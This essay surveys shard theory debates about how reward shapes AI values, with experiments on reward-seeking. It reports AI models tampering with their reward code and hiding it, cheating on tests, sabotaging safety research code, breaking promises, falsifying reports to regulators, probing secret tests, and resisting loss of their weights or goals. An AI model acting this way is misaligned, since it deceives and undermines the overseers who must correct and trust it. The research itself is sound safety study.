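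Turner replied that his chess games and mazes do require thought and do end with diamonds. He agreed that the AI would acquire other values too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a simple example of how this happens, using a small artificial policy trained with a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. A separate trait that tended to accompany quality became more common even though nothing rewarded it, and it became rarer when the researchers reversed the correlation. The Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population, predicted the changes. A trait that no available action displayed couldn't spread, which fits Turner's point that training reinforces only what an agent does.

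The experiment makes Soares's objection more precise. Turner relies on diamonds being present at every reward, but in a varied curriculum, planning and seeking power may also accompany nearly every reward. Turner lists the power-seeking shard as active in most situations. A value for diamonds therefore needs some further advantage over these other values, such as having become important earlier.

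Soares next objected that the AI would learn to value near-substitutes, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, and closeness to diamonds rather than their existence. Turner asked why it would be "rather than" and not "in addition to". He agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, and called this one of the main ways his story could go wrong, but he thought relatively simple interventions would plausibly fix it.

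The contrasting scenes with sapphires and chairs can teach the robot to distinguish diamonds from other objects, but they can't separate wanting diamonds to exist from wanting to be near them, because the robot is rewarded only when it is near one. An AI that wanted only to be near diamonds might be content with one diamond in a secure room. To separate the two, trainers could add tasks in which the robot makes diamonds and leaves them behind. Turner lists shards for seeing diamonds and being near them among the finished AI's values, so his story depends on the gambles and later tasks making the shard for acquiring diamonds stronger than either.

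### Would the AI choose to keep its values?

Soares's most serious objection concerns reflection. Many human values apply only in certain situations. Most people couldn't kill 100,000 others one by one, yet some could kill as many with a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might conclude that distant people matter as much as those in front of him, or that nearby people matter less than he thought. The strength of a feeling doesn't determine the outcome of reflection either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group while feeling slightly uneasy about it, and after some thought he may side with the unease.

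Soares expects an AI's shards to be equally sensitive to how it resolves such conflicts. In a later essay, on why he sees alignment as largely a matter of making cognition "aimable at all", he writes that the first artificial minds will probably be a "giant kludgey mess" that sorts itself out in ways its makers can't predict.

Turner replies that if the AI chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to, it will judge plans to change its own values the same way. If it considers adopting a utility function that leaves out diamonds, it can predict that this would lead to fewer diamonds, so it rejects the plan. He sees this as a strong reason to expect that, other things being equal, an AI with a strong diamond shard at the time of the handshake will end up making lots of diamonds.

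The reply works only if the diamond shard is strong and is also active when the AI thinks about its values, which may be very different from being active in a maze. The AI must also recognise that a change to its values would lead to fewer diamonds, and it must consider that change as a plan it can reject. An AI that gradually reinterprets what it wants, or that picks up a new habit through an update it doesn't understand, never considers such a plan.

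Turner conceded part of this. When the argument came up again, he repeated an earlier statement that the subject needs much more serious thought, for example "a mathematical theory of value coalitions". To illustrate the need for one, an AI might have a diamond shard with 40% of the influence, and power and games shards with 30% each. If the shards trade, each might receive a share of the future proportional to its influence, and the AI will make a lot of diamonds. If a majority can rewrite the AI's values, the power and games shards can combine their 60% and remove diamonds from those values. Shard theory doesn't specify which rule applies, so knowing the shards and their strengths isn't enough to predict the result.

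Turner expects trade between shards to be common. For instance, one kind of comet might be better for making staples and another for making diamonds, so trade could mostly satisfy a shard for each. He distinguishes this from the the case of the person who mocks a rival group, where one value directly opposes another and the more reflective value may remove it. Needing the same energy or metal is a milder conflict. But he acknowledges that things might go differently and that Soares's worry remains unresolved.

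### How strategic shards gain influence

One of Chan's nine theses is that shards that act strategically across many contexts come to control the agent. Chan illustrates it with a toy model. Each shard i has a score, zᵢ, and the agent follows the shard's advice with a probability given by the softmax function:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Two shards with equal scores each have a 50% chance of deciding what the agent does. If one scores 3 points higher, its chance is 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 95%. With a lead of 6, it is about 99.8%. If the strategic shard's score keeps rising and the other's doesn't, the weaker shard's chance falls towards zero.

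A shard's influence also depends on how many rivals it has. A shard with a lead of 3 over each of 20 others determines only about half the decisions, because e^3 is about 20. This matters for Soares's first objection because many minor values could together outweigh a diamond shard that is much stronger than any one of them.

Reward doesn't by itself give strategic shards an advantage. If the agent in Chan's model learns by REINFORCE, the expected change in the first shard's lead over the second is proportional to

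p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

where p is the chance that the agent follows the first shard, and R₁ and R₂ are the average rewards from following each. When both earn the same reward, neither tends to gain. When one earns more, it gains fastest at even odds. By the time it makes 95% of the decisions, the push is less than a fifth as strong, so the weaker shard may linger for a long time.

Unlike other shards, a strategic shard can determine which situations arise. A shard for staying healthy may lead someone to avoid the candy shop, so the candy shard never becomes active and never gets reinforced. Avoidance alone only stops the candy shard from growing. But many training methods also shrink all of a network's weights slightly at each update. If they shrink by 0.1% per update, an unused weight halves about every 700 updates. Chan thought such pressures would probably speed up the takeover.

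Turner hopes the diamond shard will be the strategic one because it forms early and then grows more sophisticated. One commenter on his essay questioned whether training works like this in large networks. A single update strengthens every part of the network that would have contributed to the rewarded action, including parts of rival shards, and larger networks may depend less on what they learned first. The commenter thought it too good to be true that gradient descent would depart from ideal learning in exactly the way alignment needs. Turner replied that sounding too good to be true was no reason for the idea to fail, since some people's learning seems to have the same useful property.

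Two toy models suggest that an early start and wide usefulness both help a behaviour win out in training. *Physics of RL* models a competition between reasoning about reward and behaviour that earns reward without thinking about it. In this model, more diverse training tasks can let reward-seeking win even if it starts out rare. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a behaviour's starting strength affects whether it wins. In Turner's curriculum, diamonds and reward are both present in every task, so neither has an obvious advantage in breadth. The winner could then depend on which one the network was readier to think about after pretraining. Turner's plan uses only imitation and extra data about diamonds to tilt this towards diamonds.

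A shard that determines most everyday decisions may still have little influence on the values an agent reaches through reflection. A commenter on Soares's essay gave the example of his strong urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it. He doesn't expect this urge to be among his values after careful thought, and his more considered values give him reason to plan around it. By analogy, an AI's final values might come mostly from the few shards most closely tied to its reflective thinking, such as shards for doing science or gaining power.

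Another commenter proposed treating reflection like any other context. The trainers could have the AI think about its own values and reward it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. This proposal fits shard theory well, and it would let researchers study part of the dispute. But an AI that understands itself well enough to reflect may also understand which conclusion the trainers want.

### When values become systematic

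Reflection may also replace values with new ones. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes an agent that learns to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone might value honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian who cares mainly about total welfare, and start lying whenever it seems useful. Ngo thinks discussions of shards tend to miss this. Shards might negotiate, but the coalition they form could leave some with almost no power. He is therefore sceptical of arguments from shards that the risk from AI is very low.

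In Ngo's account, an agent trades off simplicity against conservatism, by which he means preserving its existing values and goals. Different combinations of values could lead to very different outcomes. An AI that values curiosity, better tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world, while one that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards other agents. Each change would make the AI's values simpler, and Ngo considers such changes hard to predict or detect.

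One reader asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W instead. W might be a useful shortcut, but the agent should keep checking it against X, Y and Z. This objection is close to Turner's argument about diamonds. Ngo answered that X, Y and Z often don't determine what to do. People with strict moral rules may think it right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever and wrong to push someone in front of it, while also believing that using a lever makes no moral difference. They have to change at least one of these beliefs, and a simpler principle can settle cases that the old rules left open.

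The diamond AI may face the same problem. Its trainers could avoid defining "diamond", but an AI that combines its shards into a utility function will have to decide whether a thin diamond coating or a perfect simulation of a diamond counts. Asking which answer leads to more diamonds won't help, because the number of diamonds depends on the answer. Turner's argument covers the clear cases, since a diamond-valuing AI has good reason to reject a definition that excludes ordinary diamonds. The argument is weaker where the old concept doesn't settle what counts and a very intelligent AI can find options that nobody considered in training.

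Ngo doesn't expect this process to lead to extreme values by default. He thinks early AI systems may be more conservative than people, and that a value like human flourishing could still be fairly simple for an AI whose world model already contains the concept. Values can also become narrower, as when someone who wants to do good in general comes to care about one cause. He admits the whole account is speculative. But he also suggests that an AI might not systematise its values until it meets new situations after training, much as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning it. If so, tests during training could not detect the change because it would not have happened yet.

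### From diamonds to human-friendly values

Turner acknowledges that replacing human values with diamonds made his problem easier. Thomas Kwa's *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022) examines a version he worked out with Udell that has a more useful target. Researchers would learn how reward schedules shape behaviour in existing systems, use that knowledge to instil corrigibility in powerful models, and scale those models up to superintelligence.

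Kwa and Udell listed 19 things that would need to go right. If each had an independent 95% chance, the chance of all 19 would be about 38%, and at 90% each it would be about 14%. (The requirements overlap, so the real chance could be a good deal higher than such a product, but the plan has many places to fail.)

In several of the failures, corrigibility shards work at first and then lose their influence. The situations that activate them may stop occurring as the AI becomes more powerful. A shard that doesn't protect its goals may have them overwritten. Corrigibility shards may also stay simple while others become more intelligent. Even a successful compromise could make the AI useless. If one shard searches for powerful plans and another vetoes any plan that works against people, the second may reject nearly every plan as the search grows more powerful.

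Kwa's most general requirement is that predictable changes, such as bargaining between shards, happen before unpredictable ones, such as alien philosophy. He thinks his own concern for animals came partly from its status in his culture, partly from reasoning about the similarity between animal and human suffering, and partly from going vegan for a month and deciding that this had given him better moral intuitions. It didn't come from one shard defeating another, and a developer who knew only the rewards in Kwa's childhood would have had trouble predicting it.

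Kwa suggested that these problems might be no easier than outer and inner alignment. Turner objected because he thinks dividing alignment this way works against how minds naturally learn. Kwa then narrowed his claim, saying that if one accepts the division as sound, it isn't clear that the shard version is much easier.

The post *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* was first titled "Shard theory alignment requires magic", but the title changed because Turner complained that "magic" sounded like a claim of impossibility. The post concentrates on when the AI becomes reflective. An AI that becomes reflective too early may lock in simple goals that nobody wanted, while one that does so too late may already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Similarly, simple tasks in the curriculum may never require the AI to have values about people, but tasks that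 are too hard may teach it bad shortcuts. In the post's example, a beginner who learns chess by playing a top program over and over, with a reward for each captured piece, will learn to capture pieces rather than win games.

Turner doubted that the safe range was a narrow band between two bad ones, and thought it quite plausible that value formation is robust enough for most reasonable choices to work. The post's author asked how anyone would find that out. It is a separate question whether a plan that works is good enough if no one can know that it works. Another supporter of shard theory thought that any broadly humane set of values would do and that developers could easily find one, but agreed that reflection causes "huge problems that we don't know how to solve".

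*Pessimistic Shard Theory* disputes the idea that broadly humane values would be good enough. Its example is an AI that prevents people from dying, makes diamonds when it can, and seeks power when it can. The AI notices that people without arms and legs get into fewer fights and can't jump off bridges, and that removing people's limbs would free up resources. This plan satisfies every shard, and the AI never considers whether people will be happy. An AI with no concern for people would probably have killed them. The essay compares the first AI to families who keep dying parents alive in misery because they care enough not to let their parents die but not enough to put them first.

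This matters for Udell's calculation, which treated even a small share for human values as an enormous gain. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a partial success is worth +5 if people flourish and −20 if the AI only keeps them alive. Aiming for it then has positive expected value only if the chance of flourishing is above 80%. So a larger share for human values doesn't automatically mean a better future.

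Commenters objected, with good reason, that many of the essay's human examples involve people who failed to foresee the consequences of their actions, and that a smarter AI would make fewer such mistakes. They added that an AI that powerful could abolish hunger and disease with few resources. The author answered that it would use those resources for its other goals unless something in it cared about people's happiness. That is true of the limb-removing AI, but developers who train on human feedback would reward making people happy as well as keeping them alive, so there is no strong reason to expect an AI to value only their survival. The essay is better evidence that partial success can be bad than that it usually will be. Its author estimated a 40% chance of a future dominated by suffering if a random human became all-powerful, but 5% if that person's values first went through an idealised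 process of reflection, which implies that good reflection would help a great deal.

### Before and after reflection

Language models now reason at length in text before they act, so people can watch at least some of their reflection. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asked whether this supports the theory. One person replied that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, since they don't maximise a single quantity and don't usually treat reward as their goal. But they expected more intelligence and reflection to change both by default, and considered the theory useful only until then. The questioner correctly pointed out that shard theory already includes the claim that strategic shards take over, but predicting a takeover is much easier than predicting which shard will win.

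So a good typical outcome before reflection tells us only part of what we need to know. Suppose that 90% of training runs produce a robot with a strong diamond shard, that such a shard survives reflection with probability q, and that a weak one never does. The chance of getting a diamond maker is then

0.9 × q

The plan works about 86% of the time if q is 95%, and 18% of the time if q is 20%. Developers could train thousands of robots and measure the 90% precisely without learning anything about q.

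It may also be wrong to think of q as a frequency. If reflection tends to resolve the same conflicts in the same way, nearly all the robots with strong diamond shards might keep them, or nearly all might lose them. Someone who put q at 50% for this reason would be unsure which way reflection generally goes, and repeating the same training many times would not produce a mixture of successes and failures.

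Turner's argument gives some reason to think that q is high when the diamond shard is strong and active during reflection, and it is stronger than Soares acknowledged in his reply. But without a theory of coalitions or experiments on systems that reflect, it doesn't support a numerical estimate of q. One commenter on Soares's essay suggested such experiments, in which researchers would train a million AIs with different reward functions, make some care about bananas and chairs as well as diamonds, and study which values survive. The main flaw, which the commenter recognized, is that the AIs that seemed best might just be better liars, so the experiments would need reliable tools for interpreting networks.

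Researchers have started to study reflection on a smaller scale. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts in 54 runs. Three values appeared in most of each model's runs, and no model developed a value oriented towards deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm. This is mildly encouraging for Turner, since the models had many opportunities to drift. But the researchers measured only stated values, and warned that stable statements don't guarantee good behaviour. Rewriting a prompt also doesn't change a model's trained weights, whereas Turner's AI changes its weights.

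Yijie Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, came closer to testing whether a model protects what it values. They trained five open models to identify with different things, such as their weights, their goals or their model lineage, using plain statements that mentioned no preferences. Each version became more likely to resist losing the thing it identified with, while its attitude to the others barely changed. When given control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. A reflective AI may therefore try to preserve itself without preserving the values its developers gave it. If the diamond robot came to identify with its weights or its lineage, it could protect those through every upgrade and still stop valuing diamonds.

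## What experiments show about reward-seeking and learned values

Turner's diamond robot is hypothetical, but researchers have trained many simpler systems by reward and studied what those systems learned to pursue. The earliest of these experiments used small game-playing networks.

### Goals in small networks

The agent that learned to run right instead of going for the coin came from a 2022 study of the platform game CoinRun by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. When they moved the coin, their agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles competently. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't distinguish between the two goals.

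This result supports Turner's claim that the reward function doesn't define what an agent pursues. It gives less reason to think developers can predict what the agent will pursue instead, since the trainers had to move the coin to find out.

The same group trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, and in one version the cheese always lay in a small block of squares at the top right. In 2023 Turner, Ulisse Mini and others studied this network in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner, depending on the layout. It went for the cheese more often when the cheese was nearby. Turner's group concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on context, as shard theory predicts.

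They then looked inside the network, which turns a picture of the maze into many grids of numbers called channels. Eleven channels in a middle layer tracked the position of the cheese. Changing a single number in one of these channels was often enough to draw the mouse towards a place the researchers chose. They also recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly behaved as if there were no cheese. Neither change required retraining the network.

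The maze network is the most direct evidence for shards, but it is a modest example. It had two main goals, which had nearly coincided in training, and the experiment didn't show anything like bidding or bargaining between them. Turner has said that by "shards" he means heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence, not a loose collection of shallow statistical rules. The maze experiment doesn't show which of these descriptions fits a large model.

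Turner later said he had mostly stopped writing about the theory because he got stuck and burned out, and because theoretical progress seemed less important when he hadn't confirmed even some basic suspicions, such as that real systems develop several situational shards. He said he later found evidence for this in the maze network.

Predicting an agent's goals from its training is still difficult. Brown and Young (2026) wrote *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* because researchers still lacked a principled account of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new environments, the kind of account shard theory was meant to provide. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training pipelines, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features, among other influences, affected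 how the agents behaved in those environments.

### Why a model cheats

Language models often cheat on programming tasks, but the amount of this specification gaming is a poor measure of reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they raise reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests so that the test program skips them. The model may do this out of habit, without thinking about reward. A reward-seeker may also behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour is what gets rewarded.

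A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward". Turner lists four possible explanations:

- It is using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
- It is repeating a pattern from pretraining, where AIs often talk about reward.
- It wants reward as a means to something else.
- It values reward for its own sake.

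Turner's 2022 essay argued against only the last of these motives. A classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode, but according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, several nearby motives are comparably plausible or more so, and carry different risks. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* groups these motives together because they all centre on performing well in training and evaluations. It lists ways that current models misbehave to score well, such as training on the test set or playing down problems in their work, and calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent".

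### When cheating spreads

A model that learns one way of cheating may use others that it has never tried. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics. In a later one, it could edit a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, which it hadn't had in training.

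In 32,768 trials, the model tampered with its reward 45 times (about 0.14%), and in seven of those cases it also tried to hide the tampering. A version of the model not trained on the series of tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner reports 8 cases in about 33,000, perhaps because he counted only one kind of case. He considers the result a success for his 2022 essay because the model hardly ever tampered, even though the researchers had nudged it toward tampering and its reward function was clearly broken.

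Turner is right about the model's typical behaviour. But the same rate would produce about 1,400 cases in a million trials, and if each had earned extra reward, further training would have had many cases to reinforce. The experiment also confirms that training can strengthen actions the model has never tried. The untrained model produced no cases in 100,000 trials, so its rate was probably below 1 in 33,000, and training on milder cheating raised it to about 1 in 700.

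Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, ran a more realistic experiment in November 2025. They taught a pretrained model some ways of cheating on programming tests, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones where the cheats would work. One cheat was to make the test program stop early and report success.

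The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in chat but kept misbehaving in agentic tasks. Context-dependent values would produce this pattern, but so would a single bad value in a model that had learned which situations its trainers check.

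Inoculation prompting, which here meant presenting cheating as acceptable in the training prompt, reduced the model's other misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The same rewarded actions therefore led to quite different values, depending on how the model interpreted them. This fits Turner's view that developers have to ask which thoughts an update reinforces. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers supplied the cheats and picked tasks that were vulnerable to them.

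Turner's group has found the effect in both directions. In one 2025 experiment, Ariana Azarbal, Turner and a colleague gave a model programming tasks with a prompt that encouraged cheating. They discarded every answer in which the model cheated and trained it on the rest, with the prompt removed. After training, the model cheated more than before. Every answer in the training data was correct, but the reasoning behind some of them still focused on passing the tests.

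Recontextualization, which Azarbal, Turner and others published later that year, reverses this. The model first answers a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The training algorithm then treats the answer as a response to a prompt that permits misbehaviour, and updates the model using the same faulty reward as before. The model learns to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour. In their experiments, the method made models less likely to write programs tailored to incorrect tests, lie to users, flatter them, or favour an evaluation score over the quality of an answer.

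These experiments are good evidence for one of shard theory's more hopeful claims, that developers can shape what a model learns without first perfecting the reward. But the developers had to know which kind of misbehaviour to write into the prompt.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims to get high scores from its grader, the process that evaluates its answers, will usually act like one that aims to do what its developers intend, because developers try to reward what they intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what the model believes. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.

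This definition is broader than Turner's. It includes a model that pleases its grader only to protect some other goal, and it doesn't require the model to prefer reward over finishing the task.

The researchers taught the model the grader's preferences through thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts, because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in the prompt or suspect a test. When they showed GPT-5.5 a conflict between the grader and the user, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. In one set of documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. They trained one copy of the model on this set and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped. The documents never showed an AI obeying either the grader or the leadership, so that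 the model couldn't simply imitate one.

Write f for a feature of the model's answers, such as list comprehensions, and R for the share of answers that have it. The measure is then

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)

The gap is 0 if the model ignores both preferences, 100 percentage points if it always follows the grader, and −100 if it always follows the leadership. The researchers repeated the comparison, replacing the leadership with users or with a fictional EU law, which they expected models to care about least.

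An earlier version of the method described only one party's preferences, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required list comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and started using them. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences prevents this sort of inference from explaining the result.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. One was another version of gpt-oss-120b, and its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much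 less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned cheating less thoroughly.

The main experiment used checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did across 14 coding evaluations and three neutral matters of style. Their preferences between users, the leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the training hadn't just made the model more obedient in general.

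The researchers then studied honesty instead of style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Percentages can understate a change when a behaviour is already very common or very rare, so the researchers mostly compare odds. The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. Before it saw any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise roughly as often as in the 87% case. The result was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences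 for itself by falsifying reports to regulators.

Højmark and colleagues also collected more direct signs of reward-seeking. In one test, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray data mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The late checkpoint reasoned about this and answered 4. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please them in 39–42%, so some of these actions came without visible reasoning about graders. In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitor of internal activity detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

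These findings fit Chan's expectations better than Turner's, because reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks strengthened a motive connected with reward. But shard theory can explain this result. The model already had the concept of a grader from pretraining, and programming tasks gave it many chances to use that concept successfully, so the value attached to a concept that the developers hadn't intended. Højmark and colleagues also think that reward-seeking can depend on context. For example, a model might in ordinary chat rely on habits that please users, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

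The results come from one training run, and almost entirely from programming. In some environments the models seldom recalled the beliefs the researchers had tried to implant. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some difference between the two sets of documents favoured one party. They measured the model before safety training, so the percentages don't describe the version of o3 that people used.

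Safety training may not solve the problem, though. Developers usually correct a wrong goal by adding situations in which it leads to the wrong behaviour, as when the CoinRun trainers moved the coin. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what each new situation rewards will earn full reward, so training will have no wrong behaviour to correct. Inoculation prompting helps by bringing what developers reward closer to what they say they want, but Højmark and colleagues note that it can still have unwanted effects in new situations.

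It's also hard to find out why a model tries to please its grader. A researcher who had studied such a model before its alignment training wrote that almost any interaction led it to reason at length about what the test was really for. The model would consider what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and so on, until its reasoning was compatible with nearly any motive.

### Why reward-seeking might grow with training

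The Price equation, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* used to predict how unrewarded traits spread, also helps to explain how reward-seeking could grow. Training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by some factor, w, which averages 1. If s is the amount of some trait in an answer, then for a fixed set of possible answers

change in the average of s = Cov(w, s)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far w and s rise and fall together. For example, suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that training multiplies the probability of these answers by 1.2 on average. The probability of the other answers must then shrink by a factor of 0.95, and flattery rises to 24%. It makes no difference whether the reward was for flattery or for the clear writing that happened to accompany it.

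The researchers applied the equation to a small artificial policy, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, and to small language models. The equation is true by arithmetic for any fixed set of answers, but it doesn't explain why a trait and its growth are correlated.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work in many environments.

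This is close to Chan's argument that fewer features coincide with reward as training becomes broader. The o3 results are consistent with this argument, but they compare earlier and later stages of a single run, not narrow and varied training. The increase may also occur because reasoning about reward improves quickly with practice. Such reasoning may lead a model to try things that turn out to work, and what the model learns in one environment then helps in others.

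If the prediction is right, it is a problem for shard theorists who hope that richer training will give a model more human-like values. Developers could still add variety in ways that don't help reward-seeking, for instance by using tasks where the grader is hard to guess but the user's wishes are clear.

### Turner's two forecasts

In December 2025, Turner published criteria for two forecasts about reward optimizers. The first concerns whether anyone will publish a credible result about a system trained by reinforcement learning that satisfies all of the following:

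1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward over 70% of the time, in many kinds of task.
2. This behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it, and doesn't merely find unintended solutions.

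Turner's second forecast is that no system will become a reward optimizer spontaneously. For this to be wrong, the first forecast would have to come true, and there would have to be some evidence that the model wasn't just acting out stories about AI. Researchers could find the same behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, find that it persists after they remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or credibly trace it to reinforcement learning alone.

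None of the experiments above meets the first set of criteria, so they don't resolve the second forecast against Turner either. After fairly standard training, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, which is well above 70%. But it did so to finish the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward, and it didn't try to influence its grader. Denison's model tampered with its reward, but only 0.14% of the time, and after training designed to lead up to tampering.

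MacDiarmid's model is harder to classify. A program that stops a test early and reports success arguably deceives the process that assigns the reward, which would satisfy the third condition. But the researchers had taught the model about the cheats, and they didn't give it a series of choices between reward and task. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, is similarly hard to classify. According to Højmark and colleagues, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. The evaluator METR recorded more cheating from it than from any other public model METR had tested in the same way. This is very persistent specification gaming, but it doesn't show that the model would choose reward over the task if it had to pick one.

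Turner's criteria are reasonable for the claim he made in 2022, but they are strict enough that the claim could remain correct even as models became much less trustworthy. For example, a model that keeps its promises only when it predicts that the grader will reward honesty is a problem for people who rely on those promises, even if it never tampers with its reward signal.

### Rewarding good character

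Chan's seventh thesis is that developers can reliably shape an agent's values through its rewards. Some researchers have tried directly rewarding the values they want, which tests this thesis. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in fields such as health and education, and rewarded traits including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. On over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks outside this training, these models did better than models given the same amount of other training.

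In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in the grader experiments, for 100 steps of 512 answers each. It improved in fields it hadn't trained on and on general alignment benchmarks, and it became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for these newer models, or that the models had less room to improve.

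This is encouraging, especially since the good behaviour carried over to new fields. But a reward-seeker that recognised an alignment benchmark would also do well on it. The experiment would be more convincing if someone measured the grader gap before and after training.

Results can also differ a great deal between runs. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, score each of its own answers from 0 to 9 by no set criteria, and used the score as the training reward. Zhong did this 60 times, changing the random seed, which determines the chance events in a run, and using one of two ways to ask for the score. Every run began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

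All 60 models ended up somewhat different. One professed love for the universe, one became a Party loyalist, another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project. The models also rewarded themselves, which most developers don't allow and which probably magnifies small accidents. Still, knowing the prompts and the training method wouldn't have been enough to predict each model's character.

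The dispute about reflection depends partly on whether a model's values become more unified as it grows. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single scale of value could account for the answers. It did so better for larger models, which seems to favour the critics who expect collections of values to become more systematic. But the study measured stated preferences, and a model can give consistent answers without acting on them.

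In January 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied models' errors instead. They gave models the same task many times and measured how much of the error was random and how much was consistent, as it would be if the model were pursuing a wrong goal. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more random their errors became. Larger models' errors were more consistent in some experiments and less in others. A model's opinions might therefore become more consistent while it still makes random errors. Neither study tested for shards, so the results don't show whether shards merge.

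### Rare and hidden failures

Most of these experiments give good estimates of how often something happens in a sample of answers. For example, each point in the main o3 comparison summarises about 25,000 answers. But all those answers come from checkpoints of one training run, so they provide very little evidence about what another run would have produced.

Suppose that a developer trains n models independently and finds no disaster in any of them. The highest rate of disaster that is still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is

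1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This figure is about 5% for 60 runs, the number Zhong did, and 95% for a single run, so one good result rules out very little by itself. Developers of the largest models can't afford 60 runs, so they have to argue from smaller models or from a theory of how training works.

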